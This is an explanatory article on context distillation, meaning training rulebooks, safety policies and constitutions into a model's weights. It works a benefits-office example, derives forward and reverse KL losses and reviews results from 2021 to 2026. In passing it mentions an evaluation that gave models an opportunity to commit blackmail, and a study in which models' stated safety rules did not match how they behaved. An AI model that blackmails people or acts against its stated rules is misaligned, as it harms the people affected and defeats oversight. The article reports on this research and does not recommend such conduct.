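# Training written rules into a language model and deploying it without them

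## What it means to train rules into a model and then remove them

Context distillation trains a language model to answer without a certain text in its context as it would have answered with the text included. The text can be almost anything, from a reference article to a set of worked examples. Often it is a rulebook, meaning any written set of rules or principles meant to govern a model's answers, such as a policy manual, a clinical guideline or a constitution (a rulebook that describes the values and character a developer wants a model to have). To distil a rulebook, a developer trains the model on answers written with the rules in view, then deploys it without the rules.

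A language model can get a rule from its prompt or from its weights. The prompt is the text the model receives with each request. It includes the user's question, usually preceded by a system prompt in which developers set out how the model should behave. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes next. Anyone with access to a rule in the prompt can read it, correct a figure in it and send the next request with the corrected version. A rule in the weights is a tendency to give answers that agree with the rule. It has no text to read or edit, so in practice the way to detect it is to ask the model questions and look at the answers. An internalised rule is one that the model follows when the rule's text is absent from the prompt.

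The reasons for moving rules from the prompt into the model's weights are mostly practical. A long system prompt uses context space and computing time on every request. *When Context Returns* (2026) lists delay, serving cost and the risk of exposing sensitive instructions to end users. Xu (2026), in *A Cost That Practice Accuracy Hides*, adds that prompting fails when the rules are very long or when the model must work without them.

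### A benefits office with three rules

Suppose a benefits office uses a language model as an assistant to advise the officers who decide claims. This is decision support, which means using a model to advise or recommend an option while a person or institution makes the decision. The office has three rules.

1. Reject late claims.
2. Illness excuses lateness.
3. Send claims above 5,000 to a senior officer.

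An officer types in a case in which a claim for 1,200 arrived nine days late and the claimant had spent the previous three weeks in hospital.

| | Rulebook in the prompt | Rulebook removed |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A line saying that the assistant advises officers on benefit claims, then the three rules | The same line, without the rules |
| Officer's message | The claim for 1,200, the nine days, the hospital stay | The same |
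| Advice the office wants | Do not reject the claim for lateness; it needs no senior officer | The same |

The short line that remains in the right-hand column is there so that the request still makes sense. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, usually kept a minimal instruction in the prompt for this reason after removing the rest.

An ordinary model, given only the right-hand column, would have to guess. It might guess well about the hospital stay, since excusing illness is common practice, but it has no way to guess the figure of 5,000. A correct answer on the hospital case is therefore weak evidence that the training worked. It is much better evidence if the model refers a claim for 5,400 but not one for 4,800.

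To train the assistant, the office needs a set of training cases, say four thousand past claims. A teacher model answers each one with the rulebook in its prompt, and the office trains a student model to match the teacher without seeing the rulebook. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) defines this method, called context distillation, with the same model in both roles. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also uses a larger model to teach a smaller one. When the teacher and student start as copies of one model, the student only has to learn the difference that the rulebook makes.

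The student therefore learns the rules only through their effects on the answers. If a rule changes no answer in the training cases, the student cannot learn it from those cases.

Suppose that only six of the four thousand claims were above 5,000. The third rule is then a coverage gap, meaning a rule, exception or kind of situation that appears rarely or never in the training cases. Combinations of rules are easier to miss than single rules. All three rules apply to a claim for 6,200 that came in late because of illness (excuse the delay, then send the claim up). The office may have many late claims, many sick claimants and a fair number of large claims, but no claim that combines all three.

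A high average can also hide gaps in what the student learned. If nearly every late claim in the stock deserved rejection, a student that rejects all late claims will agree with the teacher almost every time, even though it has lost the second rule. *Learning When to Withdraw* (2026) encountered this problem with agents trained to withdraw decisions when the grounds for them fail. Training brought the models much closer to the reference policy overall, but overall agreement could not distinguish a model that withdrew the right decisions from one that withdrew too readily. The study recommends matched cases that need opposite treatment, though it presents this as a hypothesis based on the failures it observed. For the benefits office, these would be pairs of late claims that are alike except for a medical certificate.

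A coverage gap causes errors when the missing cases turn up in use. A distribution shift is a difference in content, frequency or form between the cases seen in training and those met in use. For example, a factory closure might cause large claims, once rare, to arrive every day, or officers might start pasting in scanned letters instead of typing summaries. The rules are the same, but the student learned them from different material. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, describe a less obvious shift. In use, a student continues from its own earlier words, which can lead it away from anything in its training examples. Some methods therefore have the student write the answers and the teacher score them.

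### Origins, 2021 to 2022

The method goes back to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a 2021 paper by Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They wanted an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless, and began with a prompt of about 4,600 words. It contained fourteen invented conversations in which the assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. They therefore distilled a set of examples into the model, with no list of rules.

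They use a list of numbers to explain why training the model directly on the prompt's text would have a different effect. With the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt, a model predicts 64 next. A model trained on the list gets better at continuing such lists, but it doesn't predict 64 at the start of a new text. Similarly, training on a manual's text makes a model write more like the manual, but the benefits office wants a model that answers as if the manual were in its prompt.

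The distilled model did about as well as the prompted one on many of the tests, though not all. Human raters preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues treat as weak evidence that distillation had lost something.

Snell and colleagues turned this into a general method. They compare it to typing a friend's phone number, which takes deliberate recall at first but becomes automatic with repetition. The teacher's prompt could include instructions, explanations of why an answer was right or wrong, worked examples, or room to reason step by step, and the student learned to produce the final answer without them. In the experiment closest to training on a rulebook, the student was tested on ten language tasks without their descriptions. Training raised its score, which measures overlap with reference answers, from 9.0 to 34.7, while the teacher scored 43.4 with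 the descriptions. The student thus closed about three quarters of the gap, and it needed 11.1 times fewer tokens (the word pieces a model processes).

The researchers also found that students could learn the wrong cue. They gave four tasks index numbers, trained the student to do whichever task the number called for, then shuffled the numbers and trained again. When each number had appeared with only one kind of text, the student largely ignored the number. Given the wrong number for a text, it still did the text's usual task correctly 61% of the time. Mixing the kinds of text in training cut this to 16%. In the benefits office, a student might similarly learn to accept anything that mentions a hospital.

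*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) includes a supervised stage closely related to context distillation. A model first answered a request designed to draw out harmful advice. The researchers then asked it to criticise its answer under a principle picked at random from a list of sixteen and to rewrite the answer accordingly, and they repeated this several times. For training, they kept the original request and the revised answers but dropped the principles and the criticism. The rules therefore shaped the answers through revision, whereas in context distillation the teacher model has the rules from the start.

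Anthropic had been using context-distilled models as the starting point for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Bai and colleagues write in the same paper that they stopped doing this because reinforcement learning improved the models so much more than distillation did that they saw little benefit in distilling first.

### Use in 2026

Context distillation has since been used again as one step within larger training programmes. The AI company Reflection used it to teach a safety policy to Beam, a model whose weights anyone can download. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how a model with the policy in its system prompt wrote several answers to each request, along with its reasoning. A second model discarded answers that helped with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Another model then rewrote the remaining reasoning so that it read as thinking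 about safety principles rather than reciting the policy. Reflection removed the policy from the system prompt for training. These safety examples made up 1.6% of the data at that stage, and reinforcement learning and further distillation followed, so the finished model's behaviour is a poor measure of this step's effect.

Anthropic uses a looser version of context distillation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude write training answers with short instructions in the system prompt about matters such as honesty and deference to human decisions. They removed the instructions before training on the answers. When Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to produce several kinds of training material, including conversations, answers and rankings of answers. Only some of this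 is context distillation in the strict sense.

Outside safety training, Ye and colleagues distilled system prompts for medical questions and for spotting abusive text into small models. Thinking Machines' *Prompt Distillation* describes the method as a two-stage recipe, with a toy example in which the student model learns to reply to any sentence with a two-letter code for its language. Charakorn and colleagues call safety and alignment prompts "prime candidates" for training into the weights because they would otherwise stay in the prompt for as long as the model is in service. They also note that each change to the text requires another slow round of training. To avoid this, they use a second network that takes a text as input and produces the change to the weights in under a second.

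### Reciting, following and applying a rule

Whether a model has learned a rule depends on what one asks it to do. It may recite the rule, as when the benefits assistant is asked which claims need a senior officer and replies "those above 5,000". It may follow the rule in a familiar case, such as by recommending a referral for an ordinary claim for 7,000, of a kind common in the training cases. It may also apply the rules in a new case, such as the late claim for 6,200 from a sick claimant, a combination absent from training, and work out that the claim is still valid and needs a senior officer. Success at one of these tasks is some evidence of success at the others, but less than one might expect.

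Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models to state their own safety rules in 45 categories of harm and then sent them harmful requests from those categories. DeepSeek-V3.1 said it would always refuse in 34 of the categories, but its behaviour matched its stated rules only 29% of the time on average. OpenAI's o4-mini, by contrast, refused 94% of the plainly worded requests, but in 13 categories it did not state its policy clearly enough to test. Both models date from 2025 and Mittal did not study context distillation, so the percentages matter less than the mismatch, in both directions, between stating a rule and following it.

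Kutasov and colleagues trained models on generated documents about the constitution. The models that recalled the constitution better also did better on open-ended questions about values and on a test that gave them an opportunity for blackmail. The researchers had worried that the models would memorise the text and behave as before.

Xu ran a cleaner test of the step from following a rule to applying it. Xu invented two rules for a fictional battery cell and trained two versions of a small model on questions that needed a rule once. For one version, the model that wrote the training answers had only the rule sheet; for the other, it also had a worked solution. Both versions scored 87.5% on new questions of the same kind, with numbers that had not occurred in training, so testing only on such questions would not have shown a difference between them. Xu then set questions that needed the same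 rule twice in a row, with the first result used in the second calculation. The version trained from the rule sheet alone scored 58.3% and the other 23.6%. The size of this gap is uncertain. It was 24.3 points on another set of questions, and 14.6 when Xu repeated the experiment with newly written training answers.

A model can also misapply a rule that is in its prompt. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that adding a poker decision rule to the prompts of three models did not reliably make them follow it more often. One of them, Anthropic's Haiku, already knew the rule but seemed to have trouble applying it. A teacher model with this weakness would write wrong answers, and the student model would learn them.

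### Three views on where the rules belong

One view is that rules belong in the weights, where they apply to every request without taking up space in the prompt. Another is that a model must also learn the reasons behind the rules, because training cases can't cover every situation it will meet. The opposing view is that rules should stay in the prompt, where people can read, check and change them. Developers can combine these approaches. *SkillCore* (2026) extends context distillation to the procedures that agents follow. It trains reusable procedures into the weights and has the model look up task-specific skills as it works.

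## How the training works

How much of a rulebook a student learns depends on which answers it trains on and how the training measures the difference between the student and the teacher. In off-policy training, the teacher writes the answers, as in the benefits office example so far. In on-policy training, the student writes answers without the rulebook, and the teacher, which has the rulebook, scores them. Off-policy training came first and costs less to run because a developer can store the teacher's answers and reuse them.

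### Training on the teacher's answers

The benefits office first needs training cases. It has four thousand past claims and could also invent new ones. Snell and colleagues mention three sources of inputs: a program that generates them by rule, a pool of real ones, and a language model that writes new ones. The inputs don't need correct answers attached, because the teacher supplies them. In the standard recipe, as *RoDeL* (Yan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a model reads the document and writes questions about it. A model that works from the three rules would probably write plenty of claims above 5,000, which the archive lacks. That would fill the coverage gap, but the claims might be tidier than the ones officers send, which would introduce a distribution shift.

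The teacher may reason before it answers each case, and the student can be trained on both the reasoning and the answer or on the answer alone. Snell and colleagues remove the reasoning, whereas Yan and colleagues keep it.

The office then checks the answers, deletes the rulebook from each example and trains the student to predict the teacher's advice token by token. The teacher's weights stay fixed.

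Training the student on a teacher's responses takes longer than training it on the rulebook's own text, but it may work better. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (Gou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison, using agents' records of their earlier attempts at 749 software tasks. The model solved 5.3% of the tasks without the records and 76.4% with them in its prompt. Training on the records themselves raised the 5.3% to only 8.0%, while training on what a teacher did with the records in view raised it to 51.4%.

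### Checking the answers before training

A student model also copies its teacher's mistakes, so developers usually filter the teacher's answers. The simplest filter removes broken ones. For example, Yan and colleagues drop any response that reaches the length limit before it finishes reasoning and gives an answer.

In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta described putting a short instruction, such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant", before requests that annotators had written to provoke unsafe answers. It then filtered the resulting answers more selectively and trained the model on them without the instruction. The instruction greatly improved poor answers but sometimes made good ones worse, because the model gave it too much weight and fell back on vague, generic concerns. The method could also make the model refuse more harmless requests.

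Meta therefore used it only on the provocative requests. A separate model, trained on human judgements of safety, scored the original and new answers, and Meta kept the new one only if it scored higher.

The benefits office could check its third rule with a few lines of code that compare the size of each claim with the advice, but a person or another model would have to read the answers to check the illness rule. If the teacher fails mostly on claims where several rules apply at once, filtering out its failures raises the average quality of the training data but removes those claims from it. Correcting the failed answers, either by hand or by having a model revise them against the rules as in *Constitutional AI*, keeps those claims in the data.

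### The forward KL loss

At each point in an answer, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Training compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's. Write T(a) for the probability that the teacher, with the rulebook, gives to token a, and S(a) for the probability that the student gives it without the rulebook. Off-policy training usually minimises the forward KL divergence, summed over all possible tokens:

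forward KL = Σ T(a) ln [T(a) / S(a)]

It is zero when the two models agree on every token. The loss for a whole answer adds up the values at each position.

Take a claim for 4,900 plus 300 in expenses, where it is unclear whether the total counts as "above 5,000". To keep the sum short, treat the advice as one choice between "refer" and "decide here". The teacher refers the claim with probability 0.9 and the student with probability 0.6, which gives

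0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.3649 − 0.1386 ≈ 0.226 nats,

a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

Often the office will have the teacher's written answers but not its probabilities. Training on those answers still works, because over many samples it also minimises the forward KL. The student's loss is −ln 0.6, or 0.511, when the sampled answer is "refer", and −ln 0.4, or 0.916, when it is "decide here". The teacher writes "refer" nine times in ten, so the average loss, called the cross-entropy, is about 0.551. As Song and Zheng set out, the cross-entropy equals the teacher's entropy (a measure of the teacher's own uncertainty, here 0.325) plus the forward KL (0.226). Training the student can't change the teacher's entropy, so any reduction in the average loss reduces the forward KL by the same amount.

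A single sampled answer gives only a noisy estimate of that average, and one time in ten it will push the student towards "decide here". Snell and colleagues thought this wasteful and matched the teacher's probabilities instead, which they approximated with 100 sampled tokens at each position to save memory. Gou and colleagues found no clear benefit from using full probabilities. Across six text-adventure games, students trained on sampled answers kept 84.2% of the gain that the teacher got from its records, and students trained on full probabilities kept 82.0%. The number of samples mattered much more. On the software tasks, going from one set of teacher answers per recorded attempt to sixteen raised the share of the gain kept from 31.8% to 64.8%. The office might therefore benefit from having its teacher answer each claim several times, although that adds no new kinds of claim.

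### Training on the student's own answers

In off-policy training, the student learns from the teacher's words but later has to continue from its own, a shift called exposure bias. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) points out that the student has had no practice in continuing from partial answers that the teacher seldom produces. Suppose the student opens its advice on the hospital case with "Reject this claim". The teacher never opened that way, so no training example shows a recovery, and the student may well go on to justify the rejection. Such errors can compound. Song and Zheng cite a result from imitation learning that, in the worst case, the total error resulting from a small error rate grows with the square of the number of steps.

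The on-policy context distillation of Ye and colleagues removes the mismatch by letting the student write. Each round of training has four steps.

1. The student receives a claim without the rulebook and writes an answer.
2. The teacher receives the rulebook, the claim and the student's answer. At every position in that answer, it computes the probabilities it would have given to the next token.
3. The training program calculates the reverse KL at each position and averages it over the answer.
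4. The program adjusts the student's weights to reduce the average. The updated student then writes answers to a new batch of claims.

The reverse KL swaps the two models' places:

reverse KL = Σ S(a) ln [S(a) / T(a)]

For the doubtful claim, it comes to

0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.5545 − 0.2433 ≈ 0.311 nats.

Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* that minimising the reverse KL amounts to reinforcement learning in which each token receives a reward of ln T(a) − ln S(a). In the example, the student receives +0.405 for writing "refer" and −1.386 for writing "decide here". Ordinary reinforcement learning might instead give a single reward for the whole answer. Ye and colleagues also score tokens that the student did not write, by comparing the two models at each position on the 256 tokens to which the student gives the highest probability.

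The teacher's marks are only as reliable as its understanding of the student's text. Song and Zheng warn that a capable teacher can mislead the student when the student's answer starts wrong. Once the answer begins "Reject this claim", even a teacher with the rulebook may give a high probability to words that defend the rejection. *When Context Returns* points out that the loss also doesn't measure how the student behaves if someone later puts the rulebook back in its prompt.

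### Which errors each loss penalises

The two losses can rank the same students differently. All values in this table are in nats.

| Teacher refers with probability | Student refers with probability | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.226 | 0.311 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.367 | 0.100 |
| 0.999 | 0.6 | 0.503 | 2.091 |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 5.892 | 2.292 |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

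Forward KL is large when the student gives almost no probability to something the teacher does fairly often. Reverse KL is large when the student often does something the teacher almost never does. Of the two students above, forward KL is higher for the one at 0.999, which is more confident than its teacher, and reverse KL is higher for the one at 0.6, which is less confident than its teacher.

The rule is clear-cut for a claim of 8,000, which the teacher refers to the senior officer with probability 0.999. A student that still refers only six in ten such claims has a reverse KL about four times its forward KL. This makes reverse KL attractive for firm prohibitions. Forward KL gives a stronger signal when a student has yet to pick up a behaviour, like the one that refers one claim in a thousand.

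In the last row, the student almost matches the teacher and the losses agree. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) explains why this holds generally. When the student is close to the teacher, both losses change the student's weights in nearly the same way, so the choice of loss matters only if the student starts far from the teacher or cannot reproduce its behaviour.

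Researchers call forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking because of how each behaves when the student cannot reproduce the teacher. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) illustrates the terms by fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks. The curve spreads over both peaks with forward KL but covers only one with reverse KL.

The same thing can happen to a rule and its exception. Suppose that 5% of late claims come with a medical certificate, and that the student cannot tell these from the rest, so it has to treat all late claims alike. The teacher rejects a late claim with probability 0.999 if there is no certificate and 0.001 if there is one. The student minimizes average forward KL by rejecting about 95% of late claims, and average reverse KL by rejecting about 99.8%. Either way, the student has not learned the illness rule. A student trained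 with forward KL excuses about one late claim in twenty at random, so an officer who asked about the same claim often enough would see the advice change. A student trained with reverse KL would give the same advice almost every time, so asking again would rarely expose the problem.

### Who writes the answers, and which loss to use

Most methods pair teacher-written answers with forward KL and student-written answers with reverse KL. This pairing follows from the mathematics of comparing whole answers, but Zhao and colleagues point out that a developer who compares token by token can use either KL with either kind of answer. They tested all four combinations by training a small model to imitate larger ones on mathematics problems. Reverse KL scored 2.45 points higher than forward KL on average, and student-written answers scored 1.80 points higher than teacher-written ones. Reverse KL also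 made the answers less varied, and when training used long answers, it often produced models that gave rambling answers close to the length limit. Models trained with forward KL were a more reliable starting point for later reinforcement learning. This favours forward KL when distillation is an early step in a longer training programme, as it is for Reflection's Beam.

Reverse KL causes most of the drop in variety. Zucchet and Linderman varied the loss function and the source of the answers separately, and found that student-written answers slightly increased the student's entropy, while reverse KL reduced it by a larger amount.

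Other experiments favour forward KL. On science questions with student-written answers, *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that forward KL scored higher on a grading rubric at most points in training. In two of the text-adventure games, Gou and colleagues compared the two usual pairings of writer and loss. Teacher-written answers with forward KL kept 96.7% and 98.4% of the gain from the records, while student-written answers with reverse KL kept 9.1% and 0.4%. Because the experiment changed the writer and the loss together, it doesn't show how much each contributed. They hypothesise that a student without the records rarely tries the good moves, so the teacher has few chances to reward them.

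A rule that nobody could guess, such as the limit of 5,000, poses the same problem. If the benefits assistant initially recommends a senior officer in one answer in a thousand, the 6,400 practice answers in a run by Ye and colleagues would include about six referrals. Their comparison of 256 tokens helps somewhat, since the teacher can give "refer" a high probability at a point where the student wrote something else. But the student can't practise what follows "refer" until it starts writing that word. Teacher-written answers therefore look like a safer starting point for arbitrary figures and procedures, while the case for on-policy training is stronger for rules close to what the model would do anyway.

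On-policy training can also stall when the student differs too much from the teacher. In *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran it for 200 steps on programming and mathematics tasks. When the teacher was a copy of the student trained further with reinforcement learning, the loss fell by 96.2% on average. When the teacher was a larger model, the loss fell by only 25.1%, and the student closed less than half of the accuracy gap. Training on the larger teacher's answers first did not fix this in the two cases they tried. None of these teachers had a rulebook, but the results give some reason to use the same model as teacher and student, as context distillation often does.

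*Dense, on-policy, or both?* (2026) reports one comparison that uses a rulebook and changes only who writes the training answers. It comes from a vendor, the AI company Baseten, so it deserves some caution. The teacher had a shortened version of Anthropic's constitution in its prompt, and the student was a copy of the same small model. The training cases were requests about violence, crime and privacy. The test was 50 nonsensical questions on unrelated subjects, which a model should challenge rather than answer. After training on student-written answers, the model challenged more of these questions than before, and it still answered sensible versions of them. After training on teacher-written answers, scored in the same way, it did no better than the untrained model. This is the cleanest evidence here that the writer matters when training on rules, but it rests on one small model and 50 questions,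 and the researchers say they cannot tell whether the model acquired a principle.

### Results with system prompts

Ye and colleagues tested both kinds of context distillation on two system prompts, one for answering multiple-choice medical questions and one for deciding whether a text was offensive or hateful, which they call the safety task. For both, the teacher was a frozen copy of the student with the prompt added, and training ran for 50 steps of 128 answers. They held back 500 cases per task for testing. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

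| Task and model | No prompt | Prompted | Off-policy student | On-policy student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Safety, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Safety, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Safety, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

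On-policy training scored higher in five of the six rows, though some of the margins are small. On 500 questions, a score near 75% has a sampling error of nearly four points either way. The 1.5-point margin for Llama-3.1-8B on medical questions amounts to seven or eight questions. The 5.3-point margin for Llama-3.2-3B is harder to attribute to chance. The consistency across models is also some evidence that the advantage is real.

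The scoring method favors the trained models. Ye and colleagues saved a copy of the student every two steps and reported the average test accuracy of the three best copies. The prompted model's score involved no such selection, which may explain part of its deficit. The comparison between the two kinds of student is fairer because both were scored this way.

On-policy training also did less damage to the model's other abilities. When the researchers distilled the safety prompt from a 7-billion-parameter model into a 3-billion-parameter one, the on-policy student kept its accuracy on medical questions and finished about four points above the off-policy student. Keeping the teacher fixed was also important. On the medical task, a 3-billion-parameter student reached 56.8% with a frozen teacher but 50.0% when the teacher changed along with the student. Zucchet and Linderman's experiments suggest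 that this is because extra information in the prompt makes a teacher's answers less varied, and if the teacher is also the student, each round of training narrows them further.

### Why a student can beat its prompted teacher

In every row of the table, the trained students scored higher than the prompted model that taught them. This seems odd at first, since the student is only supposed to copy the teacher. Snell and colleagues treated the teacher's score as an upper limit in general.

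Ye and colleagues saw the same pattern in their experiments on mathematics and games, and they attribute it to the training cases, which the student sees and the prompted model does not. Even without correct answers, thousands of practice questions can teach a model what the questions look like and what form the answer should take. Llama-3.2-3B's 30.7% on the safety task is lower than guessing would normally score on a yes-or-no question, so the model was probably giving many answers that the scoring could not count. The prompt specifies the answer format and training reinforces it, so some of the rise from 30.7% to 83% may come from learning the format.

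Training can also make a student more reliable than its teacher. If the right advice on a claim is to refer it, a teacher that refers with probability 0.9 will be wrong in about one sampled answer out of ten. A student trained with reverse KL might refer with probability 0.999, so it will score better on that claim even though it matches the teacher less closely. This effect can't fully explain the students' better results, because the students trained with forward KL also beat the prompted models.

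Neither explanation requires the student to have learned any rules, and the prompts themselves contained few. The medical prompt contains instructions to be accurate, reason from evidence and give a clear rationale, but no medical facts. The instructions in the safety prompt are to separate fact from opinion, notice emotional tone and weigh several perspectives, with no definition of hate speech. A higher score on such tasks means that the student got better at them, but it is little evidence of whether a student would learn a specific rule, such as a threshold of 5,000 or an exception for illness.

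Two additions would make the test more informative for a rulebook. A control student could practise on the same cases with a teacher that has no rulebook, to measure any gain from practice alone. Two more students could be trained on rulebooks that differ in a single figure, say 5,000 in one and 7,000 in the other. If these two give different advice on a claim for 6,000 but the same advice on claims for 4,000 and 8,000, training has stored the figure itself in the weights.

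## The case for putting the rules in the weights

A model with a rulebook in its prompt has to process all of it for every request, even when the request concerns one rule or none. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents*, estimate that companies' policy prompts run from about 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, while a typical question takes 50 to 200. According to *ReasonCACHE* (2026), the computation needed to read a prompt grows with the square of its length, so doubling a long manual roughly quadruples that computation, and each token of the answer also takes more computation to generate.

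Besides lowering cost, training rules into the weights keeps them in force when a prompt would fail. A prompted model may overlook a rule in a long or complicated document. The prompt may leak to users, or it may go missing, for instance when a colleague builds a second tool on the same model and forgets to include it. A company that releases downloadable weights, as Reflection did with Beam, can't rely on a prompt, because whoever runs the model writes the prompt. Training also gives the model practice on real cases, which may be why the student models trained by Ye and colleagues outscored their prompted teachers.

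Leaving the rules out of the prompt gives only limited protection against leaks, because a user who can't read the benefits office's limit of 5,000 could still work it out by submitting invented claims of different sizes.

### Training a policy manual into a model

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, tested the idea on business rules for agents, meaning models that look up records and take actions through software tools. They wrote a program that generates artificial policy manuals, with matching databases and customer requests, so that they could vary one source of difficulty at a time. They distinguish four:

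- environment: how many databases the agent must deal with
- task: how many kinds of task the manual covers, and how many values the agent must work out for each
- workflow: how deeply the manual nests its if-then conditions
- query: what special demands the customer makes

When the manual was in the prompt, nested conditions lowered performance the most, and the number of databases made little difference. Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, completed 83% of requests when the manual had three tasks and one level of conditions, but only 11% when it had twelve tasks and three levels.

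The researchers also sort the rules themselves into four types, because each type needs different training data. Their examples come from an airline's policy.

| Type of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Factual | Refunds take 5 to 7 business days |
| Behavioural | Get the customer's explicit "yes" before changing a booking |
| Simple conditional | Cancel a trip only if the customer has not flown any of it |
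| Complex conditional | The number of free bags depends on membership tier and cabin class |

A language model sorts the manual's sentences into these types and writes the training material. It writes paraphrases and questions with answers for facts, about 1,000 demonstrations for each behavioural rule, and about 5,000 simulated cases for each conditional rule, so a manual with five tasks can yield 125,000 cases. The simulation addresses coverage gaps because it can produce cases for every branch of a nested condition, including branches that records of ordinary requests may never reach.

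The model first learns to predict every token of this material, a stage called continued pretraining. It then trains on between 1,000 and 30,000 worked solutions to customer requests. The baseline trains only on the worked solutions. The program supplied the correct actions and the researchers constructed the reasoning, without a prompted teacher, so neither version is strictly context distillation. The table gives the percentage of requests completed for manuals with five tasks, after training on 30,000 solutions.

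| Model and levels of conditions | Manual in prompt | Worked solutions only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, one level | 7 | 98 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, two levels | 4 | 59 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, three levels | 1 | 52 | 85 |
| Qwen3-32B, one level | 82 | 78 | 80 |
| Qwen3-32B, two levels | 62 | 42 | 57 |
| Qwen3-32B, three levels | 53 | 36 | 47 |

The pretraining stage helped in every row of the table, and it helped most when there were few worked solutions. With 1,000 worked solutions and one level of conditions, it raised Qwen3-32B's score from 3% to 44%.

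Whether training beats prompting depends on the model. Qwen2.5-32B could barely use the manual in its prompt, so almost anything it learned was a gain. Qwen3-32B could use it fairly well, and after training it scored below its prompted score in all three rows. The Qwen3-32B comparison is more relevant to developers now, because current models are even better at working from a prompt. The worked solutions may partly explain its lower scores. When Qwen3-32B wrote its own, the trained model reached 58%, against 53% with the manual in the prompt. So training can match prompting here, though each figure comes from a single run.

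In the retail part of τ-bench, a customer-service test, Qwen3-32B completed 31 of 115 tasks (27.0%) with the policy in its prompt. It completed 27 (23.5%) after training on worked solutions alone and 33 (28.7%) after both training stages, two more than with prompting. Training cut the input by 34.8%, less than the reduction of up to 97.3% for the artificial manuals, because the customer's data and the tool descriptions stay in the prompt.

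Training a model to apply rules can make it worse at answering questions about them. Liu and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B questions about the three-level manual and scored the answers out of 100. With the manual in its prompt, the model scored 76. After pretraining and 1,000 worked solutions it scored 59, and after 30,000 it scored 13, while its success at tasks rose from 16% to 47% over the same range. The researchers suspect that the worked solutions taught it to hard-code answers to tasks. A benefits assistant trained this way might follow the referral rule without being able to recite it.

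### The identifier that stays in the prompt

In these experiments, each request still told the trained model to answer from a numbered policy document, such as #P12301, that it had learnt earlier. The researchers removed the manual's text but kept this identifier.

In training, the identifier appears in place of the manual, and the model learns to recall that manual's rules when it sees the identifier. This also lets one model hold several manuals. When Liu and colleagues trained four manuals into Qwen3-32B together, using 30,000 worked solutions, the model's score on each manual stayed within two points of its score when trained on that manual alone.

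In deployment, a separate routing or retrieval system would read the user's question and choose the identifier, which brings back some of the problems that training was supposed to remove. Suppose the benefits office serves two regions, with limits of 5,000 and 7,000. If the router picks the wrong identifier, the assistant will apply the wrong limit, and nothing in the prompt will show the officer which limit it used. A developer can also forget to include an identifier as easily as a rulebook. The task scores above all come from requests with the right identifier, so they are little evidence of how the model performs without it. A model with only one rulebook might not need an identifier.

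### Policies about images and tools

Wang and colleagues, from the same group at the University of Illinois and Amazon, trained policies into Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that reads images as well as text. They built two sets of tasks, ClevrPolicy and GTAPolicy. In ClevrPolicy, the model looks at a picture of simple coloured objects and answers up to six questions in a decision tree, such as "is there a cyan object?", to reach one of up to 55 outcomes. One version states the conditions in words, and another replaces some of them with small pictures. In GTAPolicy, 24 rules determine which version of a software tool to call, depending on facts about the user such as premium membership. Each version of ClevrPolicy has 20,000 training examples, while GTAPolicy has only 451.

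The simplest baseline trains on correct answers alone, and a stronger one adds reasoning. For the worded decision trees, the same small model wrote this reasoning with the policy in its prompt, and the researchers kept the cases it got right. This amounts to off-policy context distillation with a filter.

Their own method, TriMPI, has three stages.

1. The model learns to predict the policy's text together with questions, reasoning and answers. The loss leaves out the image tokens.
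2. The model trains on reasoned answers without the policy, as in the stronger baseline.
3. The model practises by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers in the right format. It writes half of its practice answers with the policy in its prompt, but the training treats them all as if it had written them without.

Like on-policy distillation, ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly for rules that a model is unlikely to guess. In step 3, the answers written with the policy in view give the model some correct outcomes to learn from.

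The table gives percentage scores for the deepest decision trees. The tool score is the average of two scores, one for choosing the right tool and one for filling in its details correctly.

| Method | Worded trees | Trees with pictures | Tool rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, policy in prompt | 13.2 | 5.7 | 21.5 |
| Trained on answers only | 15.2 | 14.6 | 40.8 |
| Trained on reasoning and answers | 17.8 | 14.3 | 54.5 |
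| TriMPI, first two stages | 22.8 | 27.1 | 65.5 |
| TriMPI, all stages | 77.8 | 85.0 | 76.0 |
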